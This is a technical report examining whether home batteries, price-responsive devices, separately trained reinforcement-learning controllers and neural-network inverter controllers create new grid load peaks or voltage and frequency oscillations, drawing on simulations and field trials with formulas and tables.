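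The correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.54 because price differences shrink. Buying power just to sell it back becomes less profitable, and its share of all charging drops from 44 to 20 per cent. Batteries then mostly store solar power for their own homes, so their charging varies more from home to home. But because 0.54 is still high, the formula for adding up correlated devices gives a reduction of only about a fifth in the combined swings of 50 batteries, if each battery's own swings stay the same size. Most of the improvement probably comes from the batteries charging more slowly, over more hours.

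Earlier research on electric cars gives the argument some independent support. According to Hirth's appendix, Lilienkamp, Namockel and Ruhnau (2025) modelled the European market and found that Germany's peak charging load was 75 per cent higher with fixed prices than with prices that responded to the cars. But Salah and colleagues (2015) let the price respond to cars in a Swiss region and still found overloaded substations when 16 per cent of cars were electric, in scenarios with medium or high shares of renewable power.

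### The condition for a new peak

Hirth also derives a formula for when a new peak appears. Suppose that national net load falls steadily to its lowest point during the night and then rises at the same rate, r gigawatts per hour, forming a V on a graph. When batteries charge, they add load at the bottom of the V and fill it to a level line. The line is level because the price rises with net load. If net load were still lower in one of the charging hours, that hour would be cheaper, and some batteries would move their charging there.

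Let D be the depth of the filled part at its lowest point. The filled part is a triangle with height D and width 2D/r hours, so its area is

½ × D × 2D/r = D²/r

This area is the energy E that all the batteries take in during the night. Setting the two equal gives

D = √(rE)

A local grid with a share σ of the national battery energy does the same share of the charging, σ × D at the deepest point. If its homes draw a load B for other purposes in that hour, the highest load at the transformer is

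C* = B + σ√(rE)

A new peak appears if C* is higher than the old evening peak.

In the German simulation, the critical night was 9 to 10 December. Net load changed by r = 3.9 GW per hour and the batteries took in E = 76 GWh, so D = √(3.9 × 76), or about 17 GW. Dividing this by 190,000 grids gives 91 kW of local charging per grid. The homes were drawing B = 68 kW for other purposes, bringing the total to 159 kW, 10 kW below the old peak of 169 kW. The full simulation gave 93 kW of charging and a total of 163 kW.

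With a fixed price, all 50 batteries charge at 4 kW in the cheapest hour, when the homes are using 78 kW, so the load reaches 78 + 50 × 4 = 278 kW. Hirth (2026) reports in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* that the simulation for this case also gives 278 kW.

The charging peak depends on the batteries' power rating when the price is fixed, but on their storage capacity when the price responds. The 50 batteries could fill up in 2.2 hours, but with a responsive price they spread their charging over the equivalent of about 4.5 hours at the peak rate, so a higher power rating makes no difference. When Hirth doubled the power rating and kept the capacity the same, the winter-night charging peak didn't change. The steepness of the price curve doesn't appear in the formula either. A steeper curve raises the price at the level surface, but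 the same amount of energy still fills the V to the same depth.

The close agreement between formula and simulation is partly luck. The simulation includes ε, but the formula doesn't. When Hirth removed ε from the simulation, the charging peak fell by 19 per cent to about 75 kW, below the formula's 91 kW. The formula also can't identify the critical night, which has to come from the simulation. Its prediction depends on which storage counts towards E. Hirth counts only home batteries, arguing that their lower assumed running costs let them displace utility-scale storage in the cheapest hours. Including 60 GWh of utility-scale storage would lower the predicted peak from 159 to 136 kW.

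So the formula is more useful for identifying what matters than for making precise forecasts. It also shows that the German case is close to producing a new peak, which would appear if this grid had 57 batteries instead of 50 and the rest of the country stayed the same. If the number of batteries doubled everywhere, local charging would rise by a factor of √2 to about 128 kW, and the total would reach 196 kW.

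### Retailers who guess right, and batteries that flip between hours

The hourly price can reflect the batteries' demand only if someone predicts that demand before the price is set. Under real-time pricing, retailers first buy power in the day-ahead auction, which sets the hourly prices. They pass these prices on to households, whose controllers then decide when to charge. By then the price is a *posted price*, one that stays the same however much customers buy. Ten million batteries could all charge at 3 a.m. without changing the price their owners pay for that hour.

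Hirth answers that retailers have good reason to predict this charging. A retailer that ignores its customers' batteries buys too little power for the cheap hours and has to pay imbalance prices for the rest. If retailers fail to learn, traders can notice the pattern and profit by buying in the day-ahead auction and selling later. Either way, the auction price comes to reflect the expected charging. This seems reasonable for a pattern that repeats every night, but less certain for a fleet that grows quickly or changes its software. Dutch energy companies also overreacted to imbalance prices even though they had money at stake.

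Identical batteries cause a problem even for a retailer that predicts well. Suppose 10 GW of them need one hour of charging, at either 2 or 3 a.m. In equilibrium, 5 GW charge in each hour and the prices are equal. But equal prices give no household a reason to choose the hour the retailer planned for. If 2 a.m. turns out a tiny fraction of a cent cheaper, all 10 GW charge then. If retailers expect the same the next night and buy accordingly, 2 a.m. becomes the more expensive hour and all 10 GW move to 3 a.m. The charging can keep switching between the two hours from night to night. This is another delayed feedback loop, with a delay of a day instead of two minutes.

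Hirth describes this problem, but the main simulation excludes it by calculating the equilibrium directly and assuming that households follow it. Differences between batteries would help because the batteries would not all switch at the same price. Wear costs that rise with charging power would also help, since it would then be cheaper to spread the charging out. Under some contracts, the retailer controls the battery, so no household has to choose between equally cheap hours.

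One test lets each household choose at random among the charging levels in its cheapest schedules, and the import peak is still 4 per cent below the level without batteries. However, the households choose independently, with probabilities set so that the fleet's expected charging matches the equilibrium. The test therefore shows that random differences between neighbours do little harm, but it doesn't cover a case where a million controllers run the same software and all break ties by choosing the earliest hour. Their choices would be perfectly correlated, and the flipping would probably return unless the supplier built in something like random start times.

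Perfect foresight matters less. When Hirth limited the batteries to planning one day ahead, the import peak fell by 1 per cent instead of 6. A real controller would know prices that far ahead, because day-ahead prices are public. It would still have to forecast the household's demand and solar output, and in the simulation these forecasts are always correct.

### Where new peaks remain

Hirth repeated the simulation with many other assumptions. A responding price always produced a much smaller import peak than a fixed one, but it didn't always keep the peak below its old level:

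| Assumption | Fixed price | Price that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Half of households have an 8 kWh battery | +83% | −6% |
| All households have one | +224% | +15% |
| Batteries twice as large and powerful | +224% | +12% |
| The batteries exist in only half of the grids | +83% | +4% |
| They exist in only a quarter of the grids | +83% | +24% |
| Measured household demand from Lucerne | +116% | +6% |
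| Measured household demand from Zurich | +133% | +23% |
| Electric cars instead of home batteries | +324% | +24% |

The rows on concentration describe places such as wealthy suburbs that buy batteries much sooner than the rest of the country. Their residents all follow a national price, but the country has too few batteries to flatten it. In the extreme case, where only one grid has batteries, they hardly change the price and the result is the same as with a fixed price. Such a suburb is in the situation that Han and colleagues modelled. It could have a new peak years before the country has enough batteries for Hirth's feedback to help.

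The main simulation uses artificial demand profiles. Replacing them with measurements from Zurich turned a 6 per cent fall into a 23 per cent rise, while measurements from Lucerne made less difference. Two Swiss data sets aren't enough to establish what is typical, but the main result seems to depend on how the simulation represents household demand.

Larger batteries are already common in some countries. Those installed under Australia's federal rebate programme average about 25 kWh, three times the size of those in the main simulation. Electric car batteries are larger still. The simulated ones hold 60 kWh and charge at 11 kW, which explains the 324 per cent rise with a fixed price and the 24 per cent rise that remains when the price responds.

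Hirth notes that no increase in any of these runs exceeds 25 per cent when the price responds, and argues that most transformers could easily absorb that. Whether a transformer could do so depends on how heavily loaded it already is. The runs also mostly change one assumption at a time, while real neighbourhoods can combine several. By the formula, if one local grid had 50 batteries of 16 kWh while the rest of the country kept 8 kWh ones, its charging load would double to about 182 kW. Its total load would be about 250 kW, nearly 50 per cent above the old peak.

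Local weather could also cause a problem. On a sunny day, solar power lowers the national price around noon and batteries everywhere charge. This is harmless in most places because local panels supply the power, but batteries under local cloud would draw it through the transformer. Hirth estimates that the homes would have room for about 110 kW of additional load at midday, whereas local charging could reach about 145 kW even without unusual price swings. The simulation can't show how often this would happen because its solar data come from a single broad area near Berlin, which averages out such clouds.

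### Fixed time-of-use rates and the British trial

The argument about feedback applies to real-time pricing, not to *time-of-use rates*, which set different prices for fixed periods of the day, sometimes a year ahead. If thousands of batteries start charging when the cheap period begins, the wholesale price may rise, but the household's price stays the same. The retailer pays the difference until it changes the rate. As in the fixed-price case, the local transformer has to carry the batteries' full charging power on top of whatever the homes are already using.

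Setting the rate more carefully doesn't solve this. Hirth reports that a time-of-use rate derived from equilibrium prices produced the same peak as fixed wholesale prices. Network charges that vary by time of day have the same weakness. A controller that had learned from past prices to charge at 3 a.m. regardless of today's price would have it too.

Home batteries created a new overnight peak in a field experiment in Great Britain. According to Hirth's review, Lopez Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 708 battery installations in low-income households on a time-of-use rate that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. and most expensive from 4 to 7 p.m. The average household's imports from the grid then peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above the evening peak before installation.

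The experiment used randomized encouragement, in which researchers invite a random group of customers and compare everyone invited with everyone not invited. This avoids comparing people who accept a battery with people who decline one, since the two groups may differ. *Warm Home Discount Industry Initiative Scheme* (Metcalfe and Schein, 2024), which appears to be the registration for the same trial, describes a pool of 38,821 customers, about 20,000 of whom were to be invited to have solar panels and a battery installed. The main outcome was electricity use in each half-hour.

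The peak came in the first hour of the cheap period, although electricity was just as cheap at 3 and 4 a.m. Plain timers could also produce this peak, so it is evidence of a synchronized response but not of anything specific to learned controllers.

It also describes the average home with a battery, not the load on a real transformer. If neighbours without batteries use a third as much power at 2 a.m. as at their evening peak, more than 60 per cent of the homes on a street would need such a battery before the night-time load exceeded the old evening peak. The trial also can't settle the dispute over real-time pricing, because even if all 708 homes had paid the hourly wholesale price, they would have been far too few to affect that price.

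The other field results that Hirth lists mostly concern electric cars. In an Alberta experiment with 202 electric car owners, Bailey and colleagues (2025) paid a group of them to charge at off-peak times. They calculated that, with ten cars on each transformer, these payments would more than double off-peak overloads. Ovaere and Vergouwen (2026) studied real-time pricing among about 42,000 households in Flanders and found much smaller effects. Where many households had switched to it, the peak demand of a group of ten rose by about 1 kW, and groups of 25 showed no clear change. Those households also paid a charge based on their own highest demand, which gave them a reason to limit it.

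Measurements from Denmark are less reassuring. Brylle and colleagues (2026) examined a residential substation with many electric cars, along with several industrial sites, and found that 76 per cent of overloads came at night, when power was cheap. Some loads exceeded the transformer's rating by 50 per cent. Danish customers pay an hourly wholesale price plus a network charge with fixed cheap periods. Both are low at night, so the measurements can't show which one caused the overloads.

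## Building controllers trained alone and run together

The overnight peaks in Britain and Denmark could have come from plain timers. Testing whether learned controllers add problems of their own would require training them separately and then running them on one grid, which very few researchers have done. In the closest experiment, on home air conditioning, Salter, Wilkerson and colleagues trained neural networks for each of 18 model houses in Colorado with no other house present, then ran all the houses on one simulated feeder (*Differential Predictive Control of Residential Building HVACs for Maximizing Renewable Local Consumption*, 2024).

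### Air conditioners that follow the sun

Each controller tries to run the air conditioner when the house's own solar panels produce the most, so that passing clouds disturb the grid less. It has three parts. One network predicts how the house warms and cools. It learned this from 40 simulated summer days on which the thermostat setting changed at random every two to four hours. A second network turns a number between 0 and 1 into "off" or "on". The third is the policy, which decides when to cool. The researchers trained it to minimise, over each half-hour,

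0.5 × Σu + 5 × Σ(Δs − Δu)² + 10 × (temperature violations)

Here u is the air conditioner's power from 0 to 1, s is 1 when solar output exceeds 80 per cent of its peak and 0 otherwise, and Δ is the change since the previous step. The middle term rewards switching on when s rises to 1 and off when it drops to 0. The formula has no term for the grid or for neighbours.

For the test, about 470 such homes replaced half the load on a standard 34-node feeder. The researchers simulated one July day with ordinary thermostats and twice with the learned controllers. In one of the learned-controller runs, the solar panels at each of the two largest groups of homes followed three copies of the same cloud pattern, three minutes apart. In the other, all the panels in a group followed the same pattern at the same time.

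| Change compared with thermostats | Clouds three minutes apart | Clouds at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in voltage from one step to the next | −20% | about −18% |
| Adjustments by voltage regulators | −14% | −5% |

Voltage regulators correct the voltage by switching between taps on a transformer, and every switch wears them a little. When clouds arrived everywhere at once, the separately trained controllers switched their air conditioners together. This created new spikes in load and erased nearly two-thirds of the reduction in regulator wear, but the feeder was still better off than with thermostats.

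Salter and colleagues call the simultaneous case a worst case for controllers that act only for their own building, but it may be closer to ordinary conditions than the other run. A cloud moving at 10 metres per second travels 1.8 kilometres in three minutes, and homes connected at the same point on a feeder are usually much closer together. However, each simulated house represented 4 to 18 identical homes, which exaggerates synchronization in both runs.

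The experiment shows a synchronized response, but no feedback loop can form through the grid because the air conditioners cannot change the clouds and their controllers don't measure voltage.

### Learning from logged prices

Devices that respond to electricity prices also change them. A battery controller trained on last year's prices can't learn this, because its simulator reads each hour's price from a file. In the simulator, the price at 4 a.m. is the same whether or not the battery charges at 3 a.m.

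Training on the live market wouldn't reveal the effect either. If an extra gigawatt of demand raises the price by €10 per megawatt-hour, a battery charging at 5 kW raises it by €0.00005, which is far smaller than ordinary price changes.

Retraining on newer prices only partly helps. The new log includes the effect of last year's fleet, so a controller can learn that 3 a.m. has become expensive. But if every controller learns this from the same log, they may all move to the next cheapest hour. This would be the same flipping between 2 and 3 a.m. that Hirth describes, delayed by one retraining cycle instead of one day. That prediction is an inference, and it depends on how well retailers anticipate the move, because Hirth's simulations produced much smaller peaks when the day-ahead price reflected the batteries' demand.

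A similar problem can arise without a price. *MuFlex* (2025), which presents a simulator for groups of buildings, cites a finding by Tang and colleagues that individual buildings peak at different times from the group. A controller rewarded for cutting its own building's peak may therefore fail to reduce the group's combined peak, or may shift consumption into it.

### When the other controllers keep learning

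Reinforcement learning relies on a stable environment, in which the same action in the same situation leads to the same range of outcomes with the same probabilities. For one controller among many, the probability of an outcome is

P(outcome | own action) = Σ P(outcome | own action, others' actions) × P(others' actions)

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, use a version of this equation to explain why separate learners have trouble. If the other controllers stopped learning before they were installed, the last factor is fixed. A newcomer then faces conditions it never met in training, but those conditions are stable and it could adapt to them. If the others are still learning, the last factor changes with every update, and last month's experience becomes a poor guide. Researchers call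 this *non-stationarity*.

In their review of earlier work, Salazar-Peña and colleagues describe an "avalanche effect" in homes with batteries. Separately trained controllers all learn to charge during the same cheap hours, which creates a new peak in demand and reduces the expected savings.

Training controllers at the same time doesn't always end this way. Lee, Wang and Niyato (2020), in *Demand-Side Scheduling Based on Deep Actor-Critic Learning for Smart Grids*, trained 32 simulated households together. Each could delay five appliances, and the price rose with the ratio of the group's peak consumption to its average. The households either shared a *critic* or each had their own. A critic is a network that estimates during training how well things are likely to go from each situation. The shared critic used the state of every household, but after training each household acted only on its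 own information. The shared critic gave the best results, separate critics did nearly as well, and both did better than running appliances on demand.

Lee and colleagues report two further results related to non-stationarity. In a group of eight households, costs rose noticeably when the controllers lacked the previous price, but changed little when they lacked the time of day. The paper explains this by noting that the previous price carries indirect information about what the other households are doing. Lee and colleagues also found that an algorithm with no limit on the size of its updates became unstable at higher learning rates. They attribute this to large changes in one household's policy, which disrupt learning in all the others. If so, frequent small updates to a deployed fleet would be safer than rare large ones, but nobody has tested this on a real fleet.

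### Six households that each minimise their own bill

Perfect learning wouldn't remove every problem, because the best choice for each household can be bad for the group. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) simulated households that chose when to start their appliances. The price rose in steps with total demand, and each household also received a penalty for every hour an appliance ran outside its preferred time. The controllers learned at the same time, without communication or a shared critic. Each saw the day's price table, chose its start times and adjusted its policy based on its own electricity cost and penalties.

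The researchers compared the results with schedules that a central optimiser had calculated for the whole group. Over 130 test days with six households, the highest daily cost under separate learning was more than double the highest under central scheduling. On the worst day, the households therefore paid more than twice what was necessary, because the optimal cost that day can't have been above the highest optimal cost. This doesn't mean that costs doubled on a typical day.

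A smaller example shows where some of the excess comes from. Two households each have an appliance that draws 5 kW for ten hours, roughly an overnight charge for an electric car. Both prefer to start at hour 2. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour while total demand is 5 kW or less and $10 when both appliances run. Each hour of delay costs a household $30 in inconvenience. If the first household starts on time, the second can choose among these options:

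| Second household's delay | Its own cost | First household's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 1 hour | $505 | $475 | $980 |
| 10 hours | $550 | $250 | $800 |

With no delay, each household pays $10 for each of its 50 kilowatt-hours. If one household delays its appliance by an hour, each appliance runs alone for one hour, which saves each household $25. The household that delays also bears $30 of inconvenience, so it loses $5 while its neighbour gains $25. Each further hour of delay has the same effect, up to ten hours, when the appliances no longer overlap. Neither household therefore has a reason to delay, and together they pay $1,000. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. At the optimum, one household delays by the full ten hours and the total cost, including inconvenience, is $800.

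The conflict exists only when an hour's delay costs between $25 and $50. Below $25, a household would delay for its own benefit, and above $50, the delay would cost more than it saved the two households together. Delaying a home battery is little trouble for its owner, so the conflict applies more to washing machines and to cars that people need early in the morning.

If the households took turns, each would pay $400 a day on average. Perera and colleagues show that turn-taking can be an equilibrium when the same households meet day after day and care enough about future costs. They then simulated how strategies spread through a population. Impatient populations mostly ended up with everyone starting at the preferred time, while patient ones learned to take turns more often.

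A conventional optimiser that minimised one household's bill would also choose the $1,000 outcome, so learning isn't the cause there. Learning did make a difference in an example with four appliances, which had two equilibria, one of them the optimum. On their own, the learning controllers tended towards the worse one. The experiment with six households doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of minimising each household's own bill.

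### Eight buildings that see the state of the whole grid

Salazar-Peña and colleagues got a much better result for separate learners. They simulated eight sites on a 34-node network, including a hospital, a shopping mall, an apartment building and a solar farm. All eight had batteries and traded power in a local market. The sites learned together in the same simulation under three arrangements: one controller for everything, separate controllers with a shared critic, and separate controllers with separate critics.

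According to the abstract, full separation reduced the variance of the grid balance by 31 per cent compared with the shared critic. The detailed results don't match that figure. They give these values for the balance, in kilowatt-hours per hour, where a negative number means that the sites import power:

| Training | Average balance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One central controller | −4.5 | 57.4 |
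| Shared critic | +46.5 | 93.5 |
| Separate critics | −58.0 | 39.1 |

Separate critics reduced the standard deviation by 58 per cent compared with the shared critic. The reduction compared with the central controller works out at 32 per cent, close to the figure of 31 per cent. The comparison with the central controller is fairer because the runs with separate critics and the central controller used the same learning algorithm, while the run with a shared critic used a different one.

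The sites with separate critics kept a steady balance but constantly imported power. Combining the average with the standard deviation gives a typical distance from perfect balance of 70 kWh for separate critics, 58 for the central controller and 104 for the shared critic. The separate controllers used only 9 per cent of the available flexibility, compared with 23 per cent under central control, so some of their steadiness may come from barely using the batteries. Their average market price was more than twice as high as under central control.

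Controllers trained with a shared critic discharged batteries at several sites at once to cover the same apparent nighttime shortage, and produced a surplus. So training controllers together doesn't guarantee that they will avoid a synchronized response.

The results of separate training also depended heavily on the algorithm. Soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for staying somewhat random, averaged a reward of about 3,158 with a shared critic but only 54.5 with separate ones. The algorithm used in the successful separate run averaged 2,998. Salazar-Peña and colleagues suggest that soft actor-critic did poorly with separate critics because each site's random exploration made the environment too unpredictable for the others.

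These sites were also far less isolated than ordinary household controllers. Each one saw system-wide signals, such as the grid balance, congestion and the imbalance between supply and demand. Its reward had the form

own performance × (1 + system health × own contribution) − penalties

so a site earned more by helping to keep the whole network in good condition. The controllers of Perera and colleagues saw only a price table and minimised their own costs. That difference could easily account for the opposite results, but all nine combinations of training and algorithm included the system-wide signals, so the study can't show how much they helped.

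### Controllers trained alone that exchange one number

In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) did train controllers alone. They gave each building a battery, solar panels and a controller that could postpone demand. They trained only two policies, one for buildings with normal demand and one for buildings with double demand, then ran copies in groups of 7 to 1,000 buildings. Each group had to keep its average grid use below a limit, which was 27 per cent of peak demand in the main test.

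The controllers pursue this limit through a penalty on grid use, λ. During training, λ varied at random, so each policy learned how to act at many levels of penalty. In operation, every building updates its own λ each hour:

λ(next) = λ(now) + 0.01 × (grid use − equal share of the limit)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 15. A building that uses more than an equal share faces a growing penalty and cuts back.

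In a group of seven buildings, two had double demand. Their controllers acted alone and had no information about the room the other buildings were leaving under the limit. Their λ rose to 15, and they kept postponing demand without ever catching up. The group met the limit only because some demand went unserved.

The researchers then let each building move its λ slightly towards its neighbours' average every hour. With the same policies, the group now met both the limit and its demand. Its energy cost was about 0.1 per cent higher than with a single λ set from perfect knowledge of the whole group. At a stricter limit of 20 per cent, the buildings couldn't find a solution even by exchanging values.

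The same separately trained policies worked once the buildings shared one number, so the failure came from missing information during operation. Fixed penalties were a poor substitute for sharing that number. The researchers trained 414 policies with different fixed penalties for grid use and postponed demand, and only seven stayed within the limit while keeping up with demand.

This is a weak test for synchronization, though, because the prices came from a data file, no building's actions affected another's conditions, and the limit applied to the long-run average. A thousand copies of two policies could all draw power in the same low-price hour and still meet the limit if they used little at other times.

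### Identical copies that don't switch together

Controllers that run copies of one policy can avoid acting in unison. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast-Timescale Demand Response of Residential Loads*, Mai, Nekoei and colleagues (2023) used the same policy in up to 1,000 simulated 6 kW air conditioners, whose combined power had to follow a target that changed within seconds. The controllers had trained together with a shared critic, and each received both the target and the group's actual consumption. When too many units were running, these inputs favoured switching off for every controller, but differences in indoor temperature and some randomness in the policy kept them from all doing so at once. In one version, units that exchanged messages with neighbouring houses learned to switch on one after another in a repeating pattern.

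Communication mattered less as the group grew. The table gives the typical error per house with the best form of communication and with none. The last column applies the formula for correlated devices from the beginning of this report, assuming an error of 1,340 W in each house and a correlation of 0.0054 between houses. Both values are fitted to the results without communication for 10 and 1,000 houses.

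| Houses | With communication | Without communication | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 247 W | 434 W | 434 W |
| 50 | 158 W | 215 W | 213 W |
| 250 | 115 W | 132 W | 130 W |
| 1,000 | 101 W | 107 W | 107 W |

The formula also comes close for the two sizes that weren't used to fit it. If the errors had been independent, the figure for 1,000 houses would have been about 42 W. At that size, a correlation of about half a per cent already accounts for most of the error. This estimate is rough, because some of the error may come from a delay that all the controllers share in following the target, and because the researchers selected the best trained policies separately for each size. Still, it suggests that adding more copies would barely reduce the error further.

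*Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts* (Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy, 2026) reports less success with separate learners. In the study, 25 homes, each with a heat pump, solar panels and a battery, had to hold their combined load constant. The separate learners trained together on a shared reward but without a shared critic. They spread the work more evenly among the homes than a central predictive controller did, but they couldn't keep the load on target. A hybrid that controlled the batteries centrally and left heating to a learned controller in each home performed best. Its average load was 4.8 per cent off target, compared with 8.8 per cent for fully central control.

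The separate learners in this experiment knew the target but, unlike the air conditioners of Mai and colleagues, couldn't see the combined load while operating. This may explain some of the difference, although the tasks and algorithms also differed.

### The combination that remains untested

The studies differ in how the controllers trained and in whether they respond, while running, to something they jointly change:

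| Study | Training | Shared quantity they respond to while running |
|---|---|---|
| Salter and colleagues | Alone | None |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | Alone | None, apart from the exchanged λ |
| Perera and colleagues | Together, no communication | None; demand affects the bill afterwards |
| Lee and colleagues | Together, with shared or separate critics | Previous price |
| Salazar-Peña and colleagues | Together, in three arrangements | Price, grid balance and congestion |
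| Mai and colleagues | Together, with a shared critic | Total consumption |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Together, with and without a shared critic | None for the separate learners |

None of these building studies combined separate training with a feedback loop through the grid or the price. Where such a loop existed, the controllers had trained together and had a chance to adapt to it. Commercial controllers are likely to train separately and respond to a shared price. The nearest test of that combination is the Belgian market simulation by Bruninx and colleagues, in which batteries tuned on past prices overshot more as their number grew. But those controllers consisted of two price thresholds. A search in early December 2026 found no equivalent test with neural networks or reinforcement learning.

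The search also found no test that mixed controllers from several developers. Differences between the controllers might spread out the response, or they might matter little if all the developers train on the same prices. The search found no test of controllers that keep learning after installation, with updates arriving at different times. All the results in the table come from simulations.

Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained both their policies in 27 minutes on a 16-core processor and ran 1,000 copies on a laptop. Suitable software also exists. CityLearn, which Mohammadi and colleagues used, is an open simulator for comparing rule-based, predictive and learned controllers on the same buildings. The latest version, *CityLearn v3* (2026), can represent communities with solar panels, electric cars and flexible appliances, and its description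 includes the example of a new household joining. A researcher could give that household a controller trained elsewhere, repeat this for hundreds of households, and replace the logged price with one that rises with the households' demand.

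## Neural-network control of inverters

Inverters respond within seconds, and their responses change the voltage or frequency they measure. Researchers have used neural networks to control this feedback loop, mostly in simulation. In the early studies, from 2020 and 2021, networks trained without a stability requirement could make a simulated grid oscillate, but the grid settled when researchers restricted the networks' response curves.

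### Responding to voltage and frequency

An inverter can correct the local voltage by absorbing reactive power when the voltage is too high and supplying it when the voltage is too low. A *volt-var curve*, named after the var, the unit of reactive power, sets how much the inverter absorbs or supplies at each voltage. A steeper curve makes the inverter respond more strongly to each volt of error.

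An inverter corrects frequency by changing its active power. A battery discharges more when the frequency falls, and a solar inverter cuts its output when the frequency rises. The usual rule, called *droop*, is a straight-line relationship between frequency and power. Cui, Jiang and Zhang explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) that conventional generators respond this way because of their mechanics, while inverters only imitate them. An inverter could follow almost any curve, and a straight line is generally not the best compromise between small frequency deviations and low control effort.

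Neural networks can find a better curve. In these early studies, each network takes a single input, the local voltage or frequency, and outputs the change in power. Training determines the shape of the curve that relates the two.

### Two inverters on one cable

Suppose that two neighbouring houses each have an inverter. One extra kilovar (kvar) of reactive power raises a house's own voltage by 1 volt and its neighbour's by 0.8 volts. At every step, each inverter measures its voltage error, meaning the difference from the nominal voltage, and applies the rule

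new reactive power = old reactive power − k × voltage error

where k is the slope in kvar per volt.

If only one inverter is active, it multiplies its error by 1 − k at each step, and the error shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2. If both are active and both voltages are equally high, each house's voltage also shifts by 0.8 of its neighbour's correction. The multiplier becomes 1 − 1.8k, and the error shrinks only if k is below 2/1.8, or about 1.11.

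| Slope k | Multiplier with one inverter | Multiplier with both | Size of a 5-volt error after ten steps with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | practically zero |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.5 volts |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.16 | 22 volts |

At a slope of 1.0, a single inverter is ideal because it removes the whole error in one step. Two together overshoot, and the voltage swings above and below its nominal value before settling. At 1.2, each inverter would still pass a test on its own, but together they make the swings grow until the inverters reach their power limits or disconnect.

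Very flat curves avoid this but correct errors slowly. If one house's voltage is too high and the other's is too low by the same amount, the two corrections partly cancel, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2k. At a slope of k = 0.5, the error shrinks by only a tenth per step.

For any number of inverters with the same slope, the limit is

k < 2 / λmax(X)

Here the matrix X gives how much each inverter's reactive power changes each voltage. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, measures the strongest combined effect the inverters can have. For the two houses, λmax is 1.8. For ten houses with the same effects on one another, it would be 8.2, and the limit would fall to 0.24.

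Conventional solar plants have also oscillated because of the same kind of loop. *Analysis of 0.1-Hz Var Oscillations in Solar Photovoltaic Power Plants* examines working plants whose voltage and reactive power swung about once every ten seconds when their exports reached a certain level. It identifies three critical factors: a communication delay between the plant's central controller and its inverters, voltage that is highly sensitive to reactive power at high output, and the feedback loop that connects the controllers through the grid.

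### Training without a stability constraint

Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, tested neural networks in such a loop. They used a standard simulated feeder with 33 connection points, or buses. Each controller measured only its own voltage and adjusted its reactive power by the step-by-step rule above, with a neural network in place of the fixed slope. The controllers learned by reinforcement learning at the same time and on the same feeder, but each updated its network from its own record of voltages, actions and costs. The training minimised

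Σ (|voltage error| + 0.01 × |control action|)

summed over the buses and time steps.

The networks trained without a stability constraint made the feeder unstable, with "very large state oscillations". With the constraint, the voltage errors died out. The paper doesn't report the amplitude of the oscillations or how many training runs ended in instability, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

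These controllers were trained together on the feeder they later destabilised, so the failure can't be explained by interactions with controllers that were absent from their training. Training controllers together evidently doesn't guarantee stability when nothing in the training requires it.

Cui and colleagues also compared the constrained networks with conventional linear controllers trained by the same method. The networks performed better despite the constraint. Average cost was 0.44 for the linear controllers, 0.38 for networks that all had the same slope limit, and 0.36 for networks with limits chosen separately for each bus.

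The 2020 frequency study had already reached a similar result. Its controllers were trained to minimise the largest frequency deviation at each bus plus a penalty on squared control effort. Reinforcement learning without a stability requirement could produce unstable controllers. Neural networks constrained to meet that requirement remained stable and outperformed the best linear droop control.

Earlier researchers had tried to discourage instability by adding a large penalty during training whenever the frequency left a permitted range. Cui and colleagues considered this inadequate because a controller has to be stable in every situation it might encounter, and training covers only some of them. A controller can behave reasonably throughout training and still destabilise the grid in a later test.

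### Restricting the curve

Both studies address this by restricting the shape of the curve. It must pass through zero, so that the inverter does nothing when there is no error. It must also be *monotone*, meaning that a larger error always produces a larger correction. If the curve were not monotone, a network might learn to correct less as the frequency moved further from nominal. The grid might then be able to settle at more than one frequency after a disturbance, and the proof of stability would no longer apply.

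For voltage, the slope must also stay below a limit at every point on the curve. The researchers build these conditions into the network. Each unit outputs zero until the error passes a threshold, after which its output changes linearly with the error. As the error grows, more units become active, and the slope of the curve at any point is the sum of the active units' weights.

Suppose three units have weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.7. The slope is the running sum of these weights, so it is 0.6 at first, then 1.0, then 0.3. All three values are positive and below 1.11, so both houses in the earlier example could use this curve. If the second weight were 0.8, the slope would reach 1.4 and exceed the limit. Training can set the weights and thresholds to any values that keep every running sum within these bounds.

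A single slope limit for every inverter can be needlessly strict. The voltage study gives an example with two controlled buses, where one unit of reactive power changes the local voltage by 0.20 at the first bus and 0.97 at the second. The common limit is about 2.0. Cui and colleagues instead choose separate limits that maximize their product. With equal weight on both buses, the limits are about 7.3 at the first and 1.5 at the second, so the inverter with less effect on voltage can have a much steeper curve if the other's is slightly flatter.

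### Showing that disturbances decay

The argument for stability relies on a *Lyapunov function*, a formula that assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is zero when the system is at rest and positive otherwise. If it always falls over time, the disturbance must die out.

The simplest frequency case has one generator and one inverter. Let ω be the deviation from the frequency at which the system would settle, M the inertia, D the natural damping and u(ω) the inverter's correction. The swing equation becomes

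M × dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω)

A suitable Lyapunov function is V = ½Mω², which resembles kinetic energy. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −Dω² − ω × u(ω)

Both terms are negative whenever ω isn't zero, the second because a monotone curve through zero gives u the same sign as ω. V therefore keeps falling however steep the curve is, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values of M or D.

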